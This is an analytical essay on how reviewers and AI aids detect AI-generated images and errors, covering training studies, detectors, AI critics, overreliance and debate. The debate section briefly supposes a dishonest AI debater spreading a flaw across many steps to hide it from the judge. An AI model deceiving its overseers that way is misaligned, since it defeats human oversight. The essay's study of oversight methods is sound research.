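When two reviewers disagree, averaging their judgments gives the same verdict as following the more confident one, because the average falls on the side of whoever is further from the threshold. A second look by the same person can help in a similar way. In *The Wisdom of the Confident Crowd in Medical Image Decision-making* (Hasan and Trueblood, 2022), students and medical professionals judged twice whether each cell image was cancerous. Keeping each person's more confident answer improved accuracy in both groups.

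Following the most confident person works only if people use the confidence scale in the same way. According to *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), forensic examiners decide slowly and moderate their confidence deliberately, while "super-recognizers", people with an exceptional natural talent for recognizing faces, decide quickly and with high confidence. The two groups are similarly accurate. A mixed panel that followed its most confident member would usually follow a super-recognizer, and super-recognizers also lean toward saying that two photographs show the same person.

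Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, likewise found that examiners used the whole scale while super-recognizers' answers clustered near its ends. Within each group, though, more confident people were more accurate. Averaging raw ratings also gives more weight to people who favor extreme ratings, though the problem is milder. Comparing each rating with the rater's usual range would reduce the problem in both rules.

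When reviewers are reluctant to flag items, a majority vote can miss more flaws than a single reviewer. Wolf and colleagues also tested a quorum rule, which flags an item if the share of reviewers who flag it reaches the midpoint between their average hit and false-alarm rates. If three independent reviewers each catch 40% of flawed items and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones, the midpoint is 22.5%, so one flag is enough. The panel would then catch 78% of flawed items, compared with 35% by majority vote, and wrongly flag 14% of sound ones.

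Majority voting also loses information when reviewers look in different places. Juni and Eckstein (2017), in *The wisdom of crowds for visual search*, found that pooling judgments helps more when people search an image than when they judge a single known spot, and that averaging confidence beats majority voting in searches. People see fine detail only near where they are looking, and nobody inspects every part of a large image. The few who looked at the target may be very sure of it, but the majority who missed it can outvote them.

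A long proof with one wrong line poses the same problem. If three referees each have an independent 60% chance of finding the error, at least two will find it 65% of the time, but at least one will find it 94% of the time. A referee who finds the error can point to the line, which a radiologist with a vague suspicion often can't do. The others can then check that step, so a panel that follows up every specific objection can catch more errors without rejecting a proof on one person's word.

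## Training reviewers and giving them a genuine item to compare

Pooling verdicts makes better use of the ability reviewers already have, but it can't give them ability they lack. Training might, and so might a genuine item to compare with the doubtful one. Both have raised people's scores in experiments. But reviewers can catch more fakes either by getting better at telling them from genuine items, which raises d′, or by flagging more items whether fake or genuine, which lowers c.

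An aid for reviewers is worthwhile only if it raises d′, which measures how well they distinguish fake items from genuine ones. An organization that just wants more flags can ask its reviewers for them and accept the extra false alarms. A test of any aid therefore has to include genuine items and count how often reviewers flag them. If a course showed people only fakes and then tested them on more fakes, it would look successful even if they had only learned to be more suspicious.

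### Training intelligence analysts

Kamali and colleagues had their 32 US intelligence analysts judge 40 images, attend a 30-minute online presentation, and then judge 40 more. About half of the images were photographs of people, and the rest were AI-generated pictures of similar people in similar poses. The presentation covered five kinds of artifact: impossible anatomy such as merged fingers, an unnatural style such as waxy skin, objects that could not work, shadows or reflections that break the laws of physics, and scenes that are culturally or historically out of place. It used 50 AI-generated images and 7 real ones. The real ones had ordinary photographic flaws, such as compression marks, so that the analysts would learn not to treat every flaw as a sign of AI.

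The analysts' d′ rose by 0.36 from about 1.1 (P = 0.003). Their c fell by 0.12, a small shift toward answering "AI" that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.23). The training therefore passed the test. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the improvement in d′ would have raised their hit rate from about 43% to 57%.

Kamali and colleagues also report that accuracy rose 9 percentage points from 72% (95% confidence interval for the gain, 2.7 to 15.4). They attribute the gain mainly to real photographs, reporting increases of 14.2 points for those and 39.8 points for portraits. But these figures measure differences between the test images rather than the effect of training.

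The researchers split the images into two sets. Some analysts judged set A before the training and set B after it, and the others did the reverse. Suppose training adds t points to accuracy and set A is s points easier than set B. Accuracy then changes by t − s for analysts who start with set A, because they move on to harder images, and by t + s for those who start with set B. Kamali and colleagues subtracted the first change from the second, which cancels out the effect of training and leaves 2s. Averaging the two changes would have given t, the effect of training.

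According to their regression table, accuracy rose by about 1 point among analysts who started with set A and by 10 points among those who started with set B. The average gain from training was therefore about 5.5 points, from roughly 70% to 75.5%. The same calculation gives a gain of about 8 points on AI-generated images and 3 on real photographs, the reverse of the reported pattern. These rates imply that d′ rose by 0.38 and c fell by 0.11, very close to the published values. The published values were averaged over both groups, so the problem did not affect them.

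The result for portraits has the same flaw. The 39.8-point figure means that the portraits in set A were about 20 points easier than those in set B. Kamali and colleagues suggest that training helped with portraits because close-ups hide the hands, which analysts had relied on before. That may be true, but the published figures aren't a test of it.

Every analyst took the course between the two sets, so the 5.5 points include any benefit from practice. Practice alone probably adds little, since in Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, untrained people did no better on a second set of images two weeks after the first. Five of the test images had also appeared in the presentation, but even remembering all five perfectly would explain only about 1.5 points.

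Analysts with no digital forensics experience improved by 9.2 points, while those with more than a year of experience improved by 2.0. The inexperienced analysts started about 11 points lower, and each group had only about ten people, so this is weak evidence that beginners benefit most.

The analysts' written reasons also became more specific. Before the training, typical comments were "fingers" or "something looks off". Afterward, one analyst objected that "doors don't open unto empty space". A panel can check a specific objection like that. However, only 11 analysts left comments both before and after, so the change may partly reflect who chose to comment.

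### Courses that make people suspicious

Other courses have raised the hit rate more, partly by making people more willing to flag items. In Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025), *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, 237 people judged 32 faces in each of three rounds, with a training session before the second and third. One group studied enlarged examples of flaws in fake faces, such as mismatched earrings or blotchy skin. Another saw sets of real faces, each followed by a synthetic face that combined their features. A third group did both.

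In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained people for about five minutes. The researchers pointed out the flaws in six fake faces, then gave participants ten practice trials with feedback. Separate groups took the test with and without the training.

| | Fakes caught | Real images flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
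| Kamali and colleagues, analysts | 78% → 86% | 36% → 33% | 1.1 → 1.5 | −0.2 → −0.3 |
| Chen and colleagues, after one session | 52% → 71% | 36% → 41% | 0.4 → 0.8 | 0.2 → −0.2 |
| Gray and colleagues, super-recognizers | 41% → 64% | 37% → 36% | 0.0 → 0.7 | 0.3 → 0.0 |
| Gray and colleagues, ordinary participants | 31% → 51% | 46% → 51% | −0.5 → −0.1 | 0.3 → 0.0 |

(The rates for the analysts come from the recalculation above, and Gray's false-alarm rates are estimates from the average d′ and c.)

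Chen's participants became better at the task and more suspicious. If only their d′ had changed, their hit rate would have risen from 52% to about 60%, and their false-alarm rate would have fallen from 36% to about 29%. The remaining 11 points of the rise in hits came from a lower threshold, which also made them less accurate on real faces. A second session raised false alarms a little further and did not improve d′.

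People who had seen only fakes during training did worst on real faces. Among those who had scored above the median in the first round, accuracy on real faces fell from 76% to 54% over the two sessions. In the two groups whose training included real faces, it fell from 78% to 72% and from 79% to 70%. Some decline is normal in any group selected for a high first score, but that can't explain why one group declined so much more than the others. Chen and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the lack of confirmed real faces. Someone who sees odd earrings only on fakes doesn't learn how often real people wear them.

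Kamali and colleagues say Gray's training lowered accuracy on real faces. This seems true only of the ordinary participants, whose false-alarm rate rose by about 5 points. The super-recognizers caught many more fakes after training, with no rise in false alarms.

The ordinary participants were also no use as reviewers after training. Without it, they found the AI-generated faces more convincing than the real ones, which is why their d′ was negative. Training corrected most of that mistake but only brought them up to chance. Their hit rate rose from 31% to 51%, but after training they also flagged about half of the real faces.

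### Tips, examples and games

Geissler and colleagues compared five kinds of training in an experiment with 1,112 Americans, then repeated it with 561 more. One group read short written tips on the same five kinds of artifact that Kamali's analysts studied. A second saw each tip with an example image, and a third played a timed game of clicking on the error in each image. A fourth practiced on ten images with feedback but no tips, and a fifth read a paragraph on how image generators work. Each person then judged ten fake images and five real ones.

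| Training | Fakes caught | Real images flagged | d′ | Fakes caught (repeat) | Real images flagged (repeat) | d′ (repeat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 16% | 1.28 | 68% | 17% | 1.45 |
| Written tips | 69% | 17% | 1.44 | 80% | 22% | 1.59 |
| Tips with example images | 74% | 20% | 1.49 | 81% | 17% | 1.84 |
| Game | 66% | 19% | 1.30 | 78% | 25% | 1.43 |
| Practice with feedback | 60% | 16% | 1.26 | 69% | 15% | 1.54 |
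| How generators work | 64% | 16% | 1.37 | 72% | 20% | 1.43 |

The game's results show why the hit rate alone is not enough. In the repeat, players caught 9 points more of the fakes than untrained people did, a statistically significant improvement. But they also flagged 8.5 points more of the real images as fake, and their d′ was no higher, so the game had taught them to say "fake" more often.

People given tips with example images did best in both experiments. Their d′ was 0.21 higher than that of untrained people in the first experiment and 0.39 higher in the repeat. The margins of error are very roughly 0.2 and 0.3, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Written tips alone added about 0.15 each time, which could be chance.

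The data from Geissler and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that the training did not make people more skeptical of real images. They tested whether any change was smaller than 5 points, and the results were inconclusive. For tips with examples in the first experiment, the confidence interval includes a loss of up to 9 points of accuracy on real images.

An older experiment by Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2023) tested three kinds of training. As Gray and colleagues describe it, one group saw labeled fakes, a second read advice about typical flaws, and a third read the advice and got reminders. All three were right about 60% of the time, compared with 51% for people without training, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is the usual evidence that checklists don't work, but it doesn't show that advice is useless, because a 9-point improvement would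 be worth having if it were real. Together, the two experiments suggest that a written checklist helps a little at best and that pictures of the flaws make it more useful.

The poor result for practice with feedback is also inconclusive, because ten images is very little practice compared with the years fingerprint examiners need.

### How long the benefit lasts

Most of the benefit in Geissler's experiments had gone two weeks later. The advantage in d′ from tips with example images fell from 0.21 to 0.08 in the first experiment and from 0.39 to 0.16 in the repeat. The training was very brief, so the benefit might last longer with a longer course or regular refreshers. Kamali and colleagues did not retest the analysts, so their improvement may have faded just as quickly.

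A new generator can make a lesson obsolete even if reviewers remember it. The fakes in Kamali's study came from 2024 systems, including Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly. If a later system draws hands correctly, a reviewer trained to look for merged fingers loses that clue and may take well-drawn hands as a sign that a picture is real. Gilbert (2026) reports in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* that many people already judge faces by outdated cues.

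Chen's experiment includes a small test of whether training carries over to another generator. All the fakes in the training came from StyleGAN3, a face generator, but half of those in the test came from its predecessor, StyleGAN2, and had no obvious flaws. The reported averages imply that d′ rose by about the same amount for both generators, from about 0 to 0.45 on the StyleGAN2 faces and from about 0.8 to 1.2 on the StyleGAN3 faces. Chen and colleagues thought the skill had transferred poorly because people still caught far fewer of the StyleGAN2 faces, but those faces were harder from the start. The two generators are closely related and were trained on the same collection of photographs, so the skill might not carry over to a different kind of system.

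Another approach is to teach people to recognize the overall impression fakes give. According to Scientific American, AI-generated faces tend to be close to the average of the faces their generator learned from, which makes them a little too balanced and conventional. Dawel and colleagues trained people to notice such differences. For example, AI-generated faces look less emotional than real ones, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*.

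Child Magazines reports that accuracy at picking AI-generated faces out of groups rose from 40% to 80%, and that a Canadian laboratory obtained equally strong results. If each group had three faces, as in the published example, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.2 to 1.7. Participants had to pick one face every time, so they could not have improved by flagging more faces as AI-generated.

This gain is much larger than those in the other experiments. Blandness might also remain a useful cue for longer than merged fingers, because it results from how generators learn. But someone making a fake can ask for a lopsided face with a strong expression. Dawel and colleagues used StyleGAN faces, and the University of Aberdeen quotes Dawel as saying they still need to find out whether the training works on other AI-generated faces.

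All of these courses teach people to judge an item's origin, and most of what they teach would not help a referee find an invalid step in a proof. In the *BMJ* trial of 607 reviewers, which is closer to that task, training only slightly increased the number of major errors that reviewers found.

### Showing a genuine item alongside

After testing their four radiologists on single X-rays, Wang and colleagues gave them a second test. They showed each radiologist only fakes that that radiologist had missed and that the models had made by altering a real scan. Each fake appeared beside a genuine X-ray from a different patient with the same disease, and the radiologist had to say which of the two was AI-generated.

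They were right in 79.1% of the pairs with a fake by the OpenAI model and 84.4% of those with a fake by the Google model. When they had seen such fakes one at a time, they had caught only about a third. But the two tests are not directly comparable, because a forced choice involves no threshold and guessing alone scores 50%. The formula for forced choice puts both tests on the same scale:

d′ = √2 × z(0.791) = 1.41 × 0.81 ≈ 1.15

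| | OpenAI model | Google model |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught, one at a time | 30.2% | 37.8% |
| d′, one at a time | 0.91 | 1.12 |
| Correct in pairs | 79.1% | 84.4% |
| d′, in pairs | 1.15 | 1.43 |

Most of the apparent jump therefore comes from removing the threshold. With a d′ of 0.91, the radiologists should have been right in 74% of pairs even if they had learned nothing from the genuine X-ray. For the Google model, the expected score is 79%.

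The comparison probably helped a little as well, because the pairs contained only fakes that had already fooled the same radiologist. If each fake had made the same impression the second time, the expected scores would have been about 64% and 67%. But some misses are lapses that a second look would correct, so the right benchmarks lie between 64% and 74% for the OpenAI model and between 67% and 79% for the Google model. The radiologists scored above both ranges, but the size of the gain is uncertain because pooling readers with different thresholds can make the single-image d′ too low.

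The four radiologists differed greatly:

| Radiologist | Years of experience | Fakes caught, one at a time | Correct in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 43% | 98% |
| 2 | 16 | 30% | 92% |
| 3 | 13 | 51% | 71% |
| 4 | 4 | 12% | 69% |

Radiologist 2 missed most of the fakes when they appeared alone but could nearly always pick them out of a pair, so the main problem was probably a high threshold for flagging. Asking this radiologist to flag more readily might help more than any course. Radiologist 3 caught the most fakes alone, and a hospital that looked only at hit rates would have chosen this reader. But radiologist 3 may just have been quicker to flag, since radiologist 1 caught nearly as many fakes alone and did much better in pairs.

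Gray and colleagues tested the value of a genuine comparison more directly, because their pairs were not limited to fakes that people had missed. Different groups of people judged faces either singly or in pairs of one real and one fake face, matched for apparent gender and ethnicity:

| | d′, single faces | d′, pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Super-recognizers, untrained | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Super-recognizers, trained | 0.74 | 0.58 |
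| Ordinary participants, untrained | −0.49 | −0.32 |
| Ordinary participants, trained | −0.07 | −0.09 |

Showing a real face beside the fake made no consistent difference, probably because people already know what real faces look like and one more example adds little. A radiologist who has read thousands of genuine X-rays would similarly gain little from seeing another.

### When a genuine item is available

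Wang and colleagues note that a matched genuine X-ray is usually unavailable in routine care, where staff often assume that an image is what it seems to be. A hospital could keep a set of genuine X-rays for reference, but a radiologist would still not know whether the image under review was fake, and would again need a threshold for calling it fake. Even if the reference set raised d′ to the levels in the paired test, a radiologist who kept false alarms at 7.6%, as in the single-image test, would catch only about 39% of the OpenAI model's fakes and 50% of the Google model's.

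Comparing a suspect item with its own original is much more useful than comparing it with a similar item. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could use AI to add a disease to their own normal chest X-ray and submit the result with an insurance claim. If the insurer obtained the original from the hospital's archive, the ribs, the posture and perhaps even the grain would match too closely for the two images to be separate scans. A journal that doubts a western blot can likewise ask the authors for the full, unedited image.

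The reviewer also has to know which version is genuine. Luo's peer reviewers could not tell altered blots from authentic ones. With both versions side by side, they would surely have noticed that the bands differed, but without reliable information about where each version came from, they would still have had to guess which was the original.

Reviewers judging correctness can compare the AI's work with a trusted solution to the same problem, as the First Proof referees could with the human proofs. No such solution exists when an AI system is the first to prove a result.

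## Detectors, AI critics, signed records and formal proofs

Training and comparison items aim to improve the expert's own judgment. Experts can also use software that flags AI-made images, AI models that list suspected errors, signatures that tie a file to an instrument, and programs that check proofs. Some of these aids sharpen the expert's judgment. Others add a separate assessment, with its own hits and false alarms, that someone still has to weigh. Still others remove the need for judgment on part of the question but leave other parts open.

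### Detection software

A detector scores each image for how likely it is that AI made it, and flags images above a threshold. It is a second judge of origin, so the measures used for people apply to it too. Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, tried three free online detectors on 48 blots made with ChatGPT and 48 genuine ones from papers published in 2015:

| Detector | AI-made blots flagged | Genuine blots flagged | d′ | c | Flags that would be right at 10% prevalence |
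|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is It AI? | 96% | 46% | 1.8 | −0.8 | 19% |
| Hive Moderation | 19% | 13% | 0.3 | 1.0 | 14% |
| Illuminarty | 71% | 58% | 0.3 | −0.4 | 12% |

If only one blot in 200 were AI-made, about 1% of the flags would be right at best.

The detector Is It AI? separated genuine and AI-generated blots better than radiologists separate real and synthetic X-rays. Its main weakness was its 50% score threshold, which nearly half of the genuine blots exceeded. When Gosselin cropped the same blots from four lanes to two, the hit rate fell to 58% and the false-alarm rate to 8%, while d′ fell only slightly, to 1.6. At those rates and 10% prevalence, 44% of the flagged blots would be AI-generated. A journal that uses a detector should therefore set its own threshold, using genuine images of the type and size it receives.

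Gosselin's fakes date from May 2024, and newer ones are harder to detect. *GAN-Blot* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) built a generator specifically for western blots and ran existing detectors on the results. Of six general-purpose detectors, the best caught 31% of a random sample of the fakes and also flagged 11% of published blots. Another flagged 29% of the published blots but only 18% of the fakes. Two detectors designed for AI-made blots did little better. One gave the new fakes much the same scores as real blots. The other had a median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on real and fake images) of 49.5% across its 120 configurations. Proofig and ImageTwin, which publishers use to screen submissions, flagged none of a small sample of the fakes.

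Retraining helps detectors a great deal, at least against generators included in the training data. In *SciFigDetect*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected about 73,000 real scientific figures and 151,000 imitations made by an OpenAI model and a Google model. Without retraining, none of the nine detectors caught more than 15% of the imitations. After training on figures from both generators, the best detector, Effort, caught 94% and flagged only 1.7% of the real figures. When trained only on the Google model's figures, it caught 28% of the OpenAI model's.

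The detector flagged only 0.3% of real figures in that last test, though Hu and colleagues treat the result as a failure. If 1% of submitted figures were AI-made, about half of the figures it flagged would be AI-made, compared with 36% for the version trained on both generators. A detector that misses most fakes can still be useful if people act on its flags and don't treat a pass as proof that a figure is real.

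Compression is a more serious problem. Saving the figures as high-quality JPEGs cut Effort's average accuracy from 96% to 72%. The average gives equal weight to real figures and to each generator's fakes, so a program that labelled everything AI-made would score 67%. Compression probably made Effort flag many real figures as AI-made. In Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026), the image-fraud investigator Elisabeth Bik describes the same difficulty with published images, which have lost the "pixel-level detail" that the camera recorded. It makes sense to run a detector on the submitted file, before the journal compresses it.

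A forger can also run the detector and discard every attempt it flags. If the detector catches 90% of fakes and each attempt has the same chance of passing, the forger needs ten attempts on average to get one through.

### Pairing a person with a model

General-purpose AI models can also judge images. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) compared four models with 136 lay people on the kind of photographs people submit in consumer disputes, such as pictures of dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. The set contained 200 genuine photographs and 1,200 imitations from six generators.

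The people were right 64.8% of the time. They caught 65% of the fakes and flagged 36% of the genuine photographs, which gives a d′ of 0.8 with almost no response bias. The models caught 44% of the fakes on average and flagged none of the genuine photographs, though newer models have since overtaken them. With 200 photographs, the models' true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.5%. Some of the photographs also came from public datasets that may have been in the models' training data.

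Suppose an organization flags an image whenever either a person or a model does. Its false-alarm rate stays at the person's 36%, because the model adds none. The table shows how many fakes it would catch if, within each generator's output, the person and the model missed images independently:

| Generator | Caught by people | Caught by the average model | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 49% | 6% | 52% |
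| GPT-Image-1.5 | 53% | 15% | 60% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51% | 20% | 61% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62% | 40% | 78% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83% | 86% | 98% |
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93% | 98% | almost 100% |

The overall hit rate would rise from 65% to about 74%, and d′ from 0.8 to 1.0. But the gain is smallest for the best generator, where the hit rate could not exceed 54% even with a perfect division of labor.

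The models' flags would also help sort the cases. At 10% prevalence, an image flagged by the person alone would be fake about 9% of the time, while one flagged by the model would nearly always be fake, though that estimate rests on only 200 photographs. A model's verdict of "real" is much less informative. It lowers the chance that an image is fake from 10% to about 6% on average, and hardly at all when the fakes come from Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

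More models are a poor substitute for a person because models tend to miss the same fakes. All four models missed the same 39% of the fakes, whereas four independent judges with the same average hit rate would all have missed only about 10%. Across images, the correlation in correctness was 0.66 to 0.84 between two models, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 between people and a model. By the pooling formula, if a person and a second model are similarly skilled, the person adds more because their judgments are less correlated with the first model's.

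The reasons people and models gave suggest why their errors differ. One fake image showed burnt toast served with fresh diced tomatoes. All four models called it real with high confidence, and GPT-5.1 cited its natural textures and lighting. One participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food with good tomatoes. People who were fooled by a texture could still ask whether anyone would take such a picture.

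Tan and colleagues tested people without forensic training, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would help a specialist. Radiologists or biochemists might share fewer errors with a model than lay people do, or they might already catch everything it catches.

### How a list of suspected errors helps or misleads

An AI critic is a model that reads a proof, program or paper and lists suspected errors, often with the passage each one concerns. A reviewer with this list can check whether line 40 contains a particular error, which is much easier than searching 400 lines for any error. But the reviewer may also reject sound work because the critic reported an error that isn't there, or assume from a short list that there are no other errors.

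Suppose each flawed item contains one error. The critic lists the error in a share q of these items, and the reviewer accepts a share v of the correct accusations. When the critic misses the error, the reviewer finds it anyway in a share h of cases. Then

team hit rate = qv + (1 − q)h

If q is 0.7, v is 0.9 and h is 0.4, the team catches 0.63 + 0.12, or 75% of the flawed items. If the reviewer stops searching beyond the list, h falls to zero and the team catches 63%, fewer than the critic's 70%. The team beats the critic on hits only if the errors the reviewer adds outnumber the genuine ones the reviewer dismisses:

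(1 − q)h > q(1 − v)

In this example, h must exceed 0.23. As critics improve, 1 − q shrinks, so the condition gets harder to meet. With q at 0.9, a reviewer who still dismissed one correct accusation in ten would have to find more than 90% of the errors the critic missed.

When an AI critic does most of the searching for flaws, the reviewer may contribute more by filtering out false alarms. If the critic wrongly flags half of all sound items and the reviewer accepts one in ten of those flags, the critic alone has a false-alarm rate of 50%, but its list adds at most 5 percentage points to the reviewer's own rate.

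In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) gave some contractors reviewing code a list of comments from CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI had trained to criticize code. Contractors working with a critic model caught about as many bugs as critic models did alone, and reported fewer that didn't exist. The contractors often kept or deleted the model's comments and less often added their own. OpenAI's summary, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports that people with the critic's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time.

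The unaided contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower hit rate mainly to shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with particular software libraries. A critic can help with both problems, but a specialist in the relevant library would probably have gained less from it.

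### Critics of research papers

Newer AI critics find many errors in published research. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that raised 316 objections to 60 AI papers. Human researchers confirmed 263 of them (83%) and considered 86 substantive, about one in four of all the objections. The other 53 were false, nearly one per paper, so a journal that rejected every paper with an objection would reject many sound ones. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes.

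In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. Referees in the *BMJ* trials found between a quarter and a third of the major planted errors, but the papers and errors were different, so the comparison is only suggestive. Litvak did not count false accusations, which would also add up if the systems' lists were combined.

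The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. A critic that checks each statement in turn has no statement to flag when information is missing. A human reviewer working with such a critic might do better to ask what a paper of this kind should contain, such as a rule for excluding participants, than to reread the same sentences.

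People and AI systems tend to comment on different things. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), human reviewers wrote 80% of the comments about novelty and the reviewed paper as a whole, while AI systems concentrated on surface details, individual claims, experiments and formal mathematics. The comments reflect what reviewers chose to raise, so they don't show that people would have missed the technical errors if they had looked for them.

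AI reviewers also widen a review by doing work that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Several were impressed that the AI had opened the authors' code and found faults in the analysis. One wrote that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code to find this out".

### Experts working with AI advice

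*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested help with a narrower task, checking court cases against a list of legal requirements. (A default judgment is a ruling against a defendant who hasn't responded.) In the study, an assistant that cited its evidence raised reviewers' average accuracy by 6% and cut the time per requirement by more than 25%. Positive predictive value generally rose, with no evidence of a lower hit rate, so the reviewers didn't gain accuracy simply by moving their threshold. Reviewers had a definite place to look for each requirement, such as the debtor's address, and the citations made the answer quick to confirm.

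The results were less favorable when clinical staff marked brief awakenings in recordings of patients' sleep. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports that teams of a person and an AI typically did not beat the AI alone at identifying individual awakenings. Some people followed the AI's advice too closely and accepted its false alarms. When the staff brought in the AI as a quality check, teams often beat the AI alone at counting awakenings, which is the figure doctors care about. By the inequality above, the staff may have dismissed about as many correct detections as they added.

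The most detailed test of how to present AI advice used online workers without specialist training. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI model check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, it was right only about 60% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71% of the time.

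Jain and colleagues therefore had people judge the 280 sentences and let the AI decide the other 1,638. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when the people could also see search results and quotations that the AI had selected. The gain may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences.

Most of the remaining errors, about 125, were in the sentences that people no longer checked, where the AI was right about 92% of the time. The sentences that people decided had about 43 errors. Someone should still spot-check the AI's confident verdicts, as with confident human verdicts.

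### Relying on the AI too much

Overreliance means following AI advice when one's own judgment would have been better. Jain and colleagues measured it by separating cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. When the AI was right, showing people its evidence, reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy from 71% without help to 86%, but the same information made them significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong. The two effects roughly canceled out. Showing only the search results and quotations raised accuracy to 79% when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong.

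Showing reviewers evidence without a verdict helps them judge for themselves, whereas they may simply defer to a verdict if they are given one. This fits the court study, in which the assistant pointed reviewers to the relevant passage. An AI critic of proofs could similarly point to a step for the reviewer to check, without labeling it invalid.

The best form of help can change as reviewers learn. After more practice, Jain's workers were right 82.7% of the time without help. The evidence no longer helped on the uncertain sentences, and showing everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered accuracy. Specialists are more like the practiced workers than the beginners, so an aid that helps beginners may do little for specialists or even make them less accurate.

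A fluent explanation can give the impression that something was checked when it wasn't. In Tan's experiment, 96% of GPT-5.1's reasons for calling an image real used a stock phrase, such as "no AI artifacts visible", and named no particular feature. Reviewers should give more weight to explanations that point to something they can verify. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice.

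### Errors that the author and the critic share

An AI critic helps least when it is prone to the same errors as the author. If a model treats a false lemma as true, it may use the lemma in a proof and then accept it when reviewing the proof. To a human expert, the proof and the review look like independent support for the lemma, although both result from the same error.

Models catch many of their own errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents that ran X-ray measurements. The lead agent introduced about half of all the errors and caught many of its own. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' errors. These shares are low partly because the agents corrected one another quickly, which left fewer errors for the person to catch. The figures also leave out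 any error that neither the person nor the agents noticed.

Pooling Litvak's systems helped so much because their errors only partly overlapped. That result may not carry over to AI-written papers, because the errors in Litvak's test were inserted deliberately, while those left in an AI-written paper are the ones the AI failed to recognize. Using a critic from another developer is a sensible precaution, although Tan's models came from three developers and still missed many of the same images.

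An expert who checks AI output with another AI tool can also miss an error that the two share. Some of the scientists in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* checked the AI reviewers' objections with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. If Claude had also raised the objection, its agreement would add little. The scientist could instead ask the agent for a test that fails if the objection is correct, then run it to get evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's opinion.

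### Debate

Debate is meant to make people less likely to follow AI advice blindly. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a person decides between them. In principle this suits technical work, because the debater attacking a false proof needs to identify only one bad step, and the judge then needs to check only that step. But this depends on at least one debater knowing where the flaw is, and two copies of the same model may both miss it. A dishonest debater might also spread a flaw across so many steps that the opponent can't isolate it.

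*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges were not experts, and the researchers arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading a short debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among judges who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half of the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

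An accuracy of 57.6% in choosing between two statements corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.3. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, so each has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. Debate helped these judges give up false beliefs, but they were still far from reliable.

Other results are mixed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser did not help. Seeing two opposing AI arguments did not help Jain's workers, but it did not harm them when the AI's own verdict was wrong. The evidence against using a single persuasive adviser is stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier study in which judges became less accurate with more capable advisers, because they agreed with them more often even though the advisers sometimes argued for the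 wrong side.

None of these experiments used specialists judging material from their own field. Specialists can check a disputed step that a lay judge often can't, so debate might help them more. But they also know more to begin with, so they may need less help. Researchers still need to test this, using sound items as well as flawed ones to see whether skilled attacks make experts reject correct work.

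### How a signature ties a file to an instrument

A digital signature can settle a question about origin without anyone looking for signs of AI. It works as follows when a camera, microscope or scanner signs an image at the moment of capture:

1. The device runs the image file, together with details such as the time, through a hash function. This turns a file of any size into a short string of digits, called a hash. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one.
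2. The device combines the hash with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. The result is the signature, which travels with the file.
3. The manufacturer or another trusted body publishes a certificate. It contains the matching public key and confirms which device or company the key belongs to.
4. A recipient calculates the hash of the received file and uses the public key to check it against the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed the file or if a different key made the signature.

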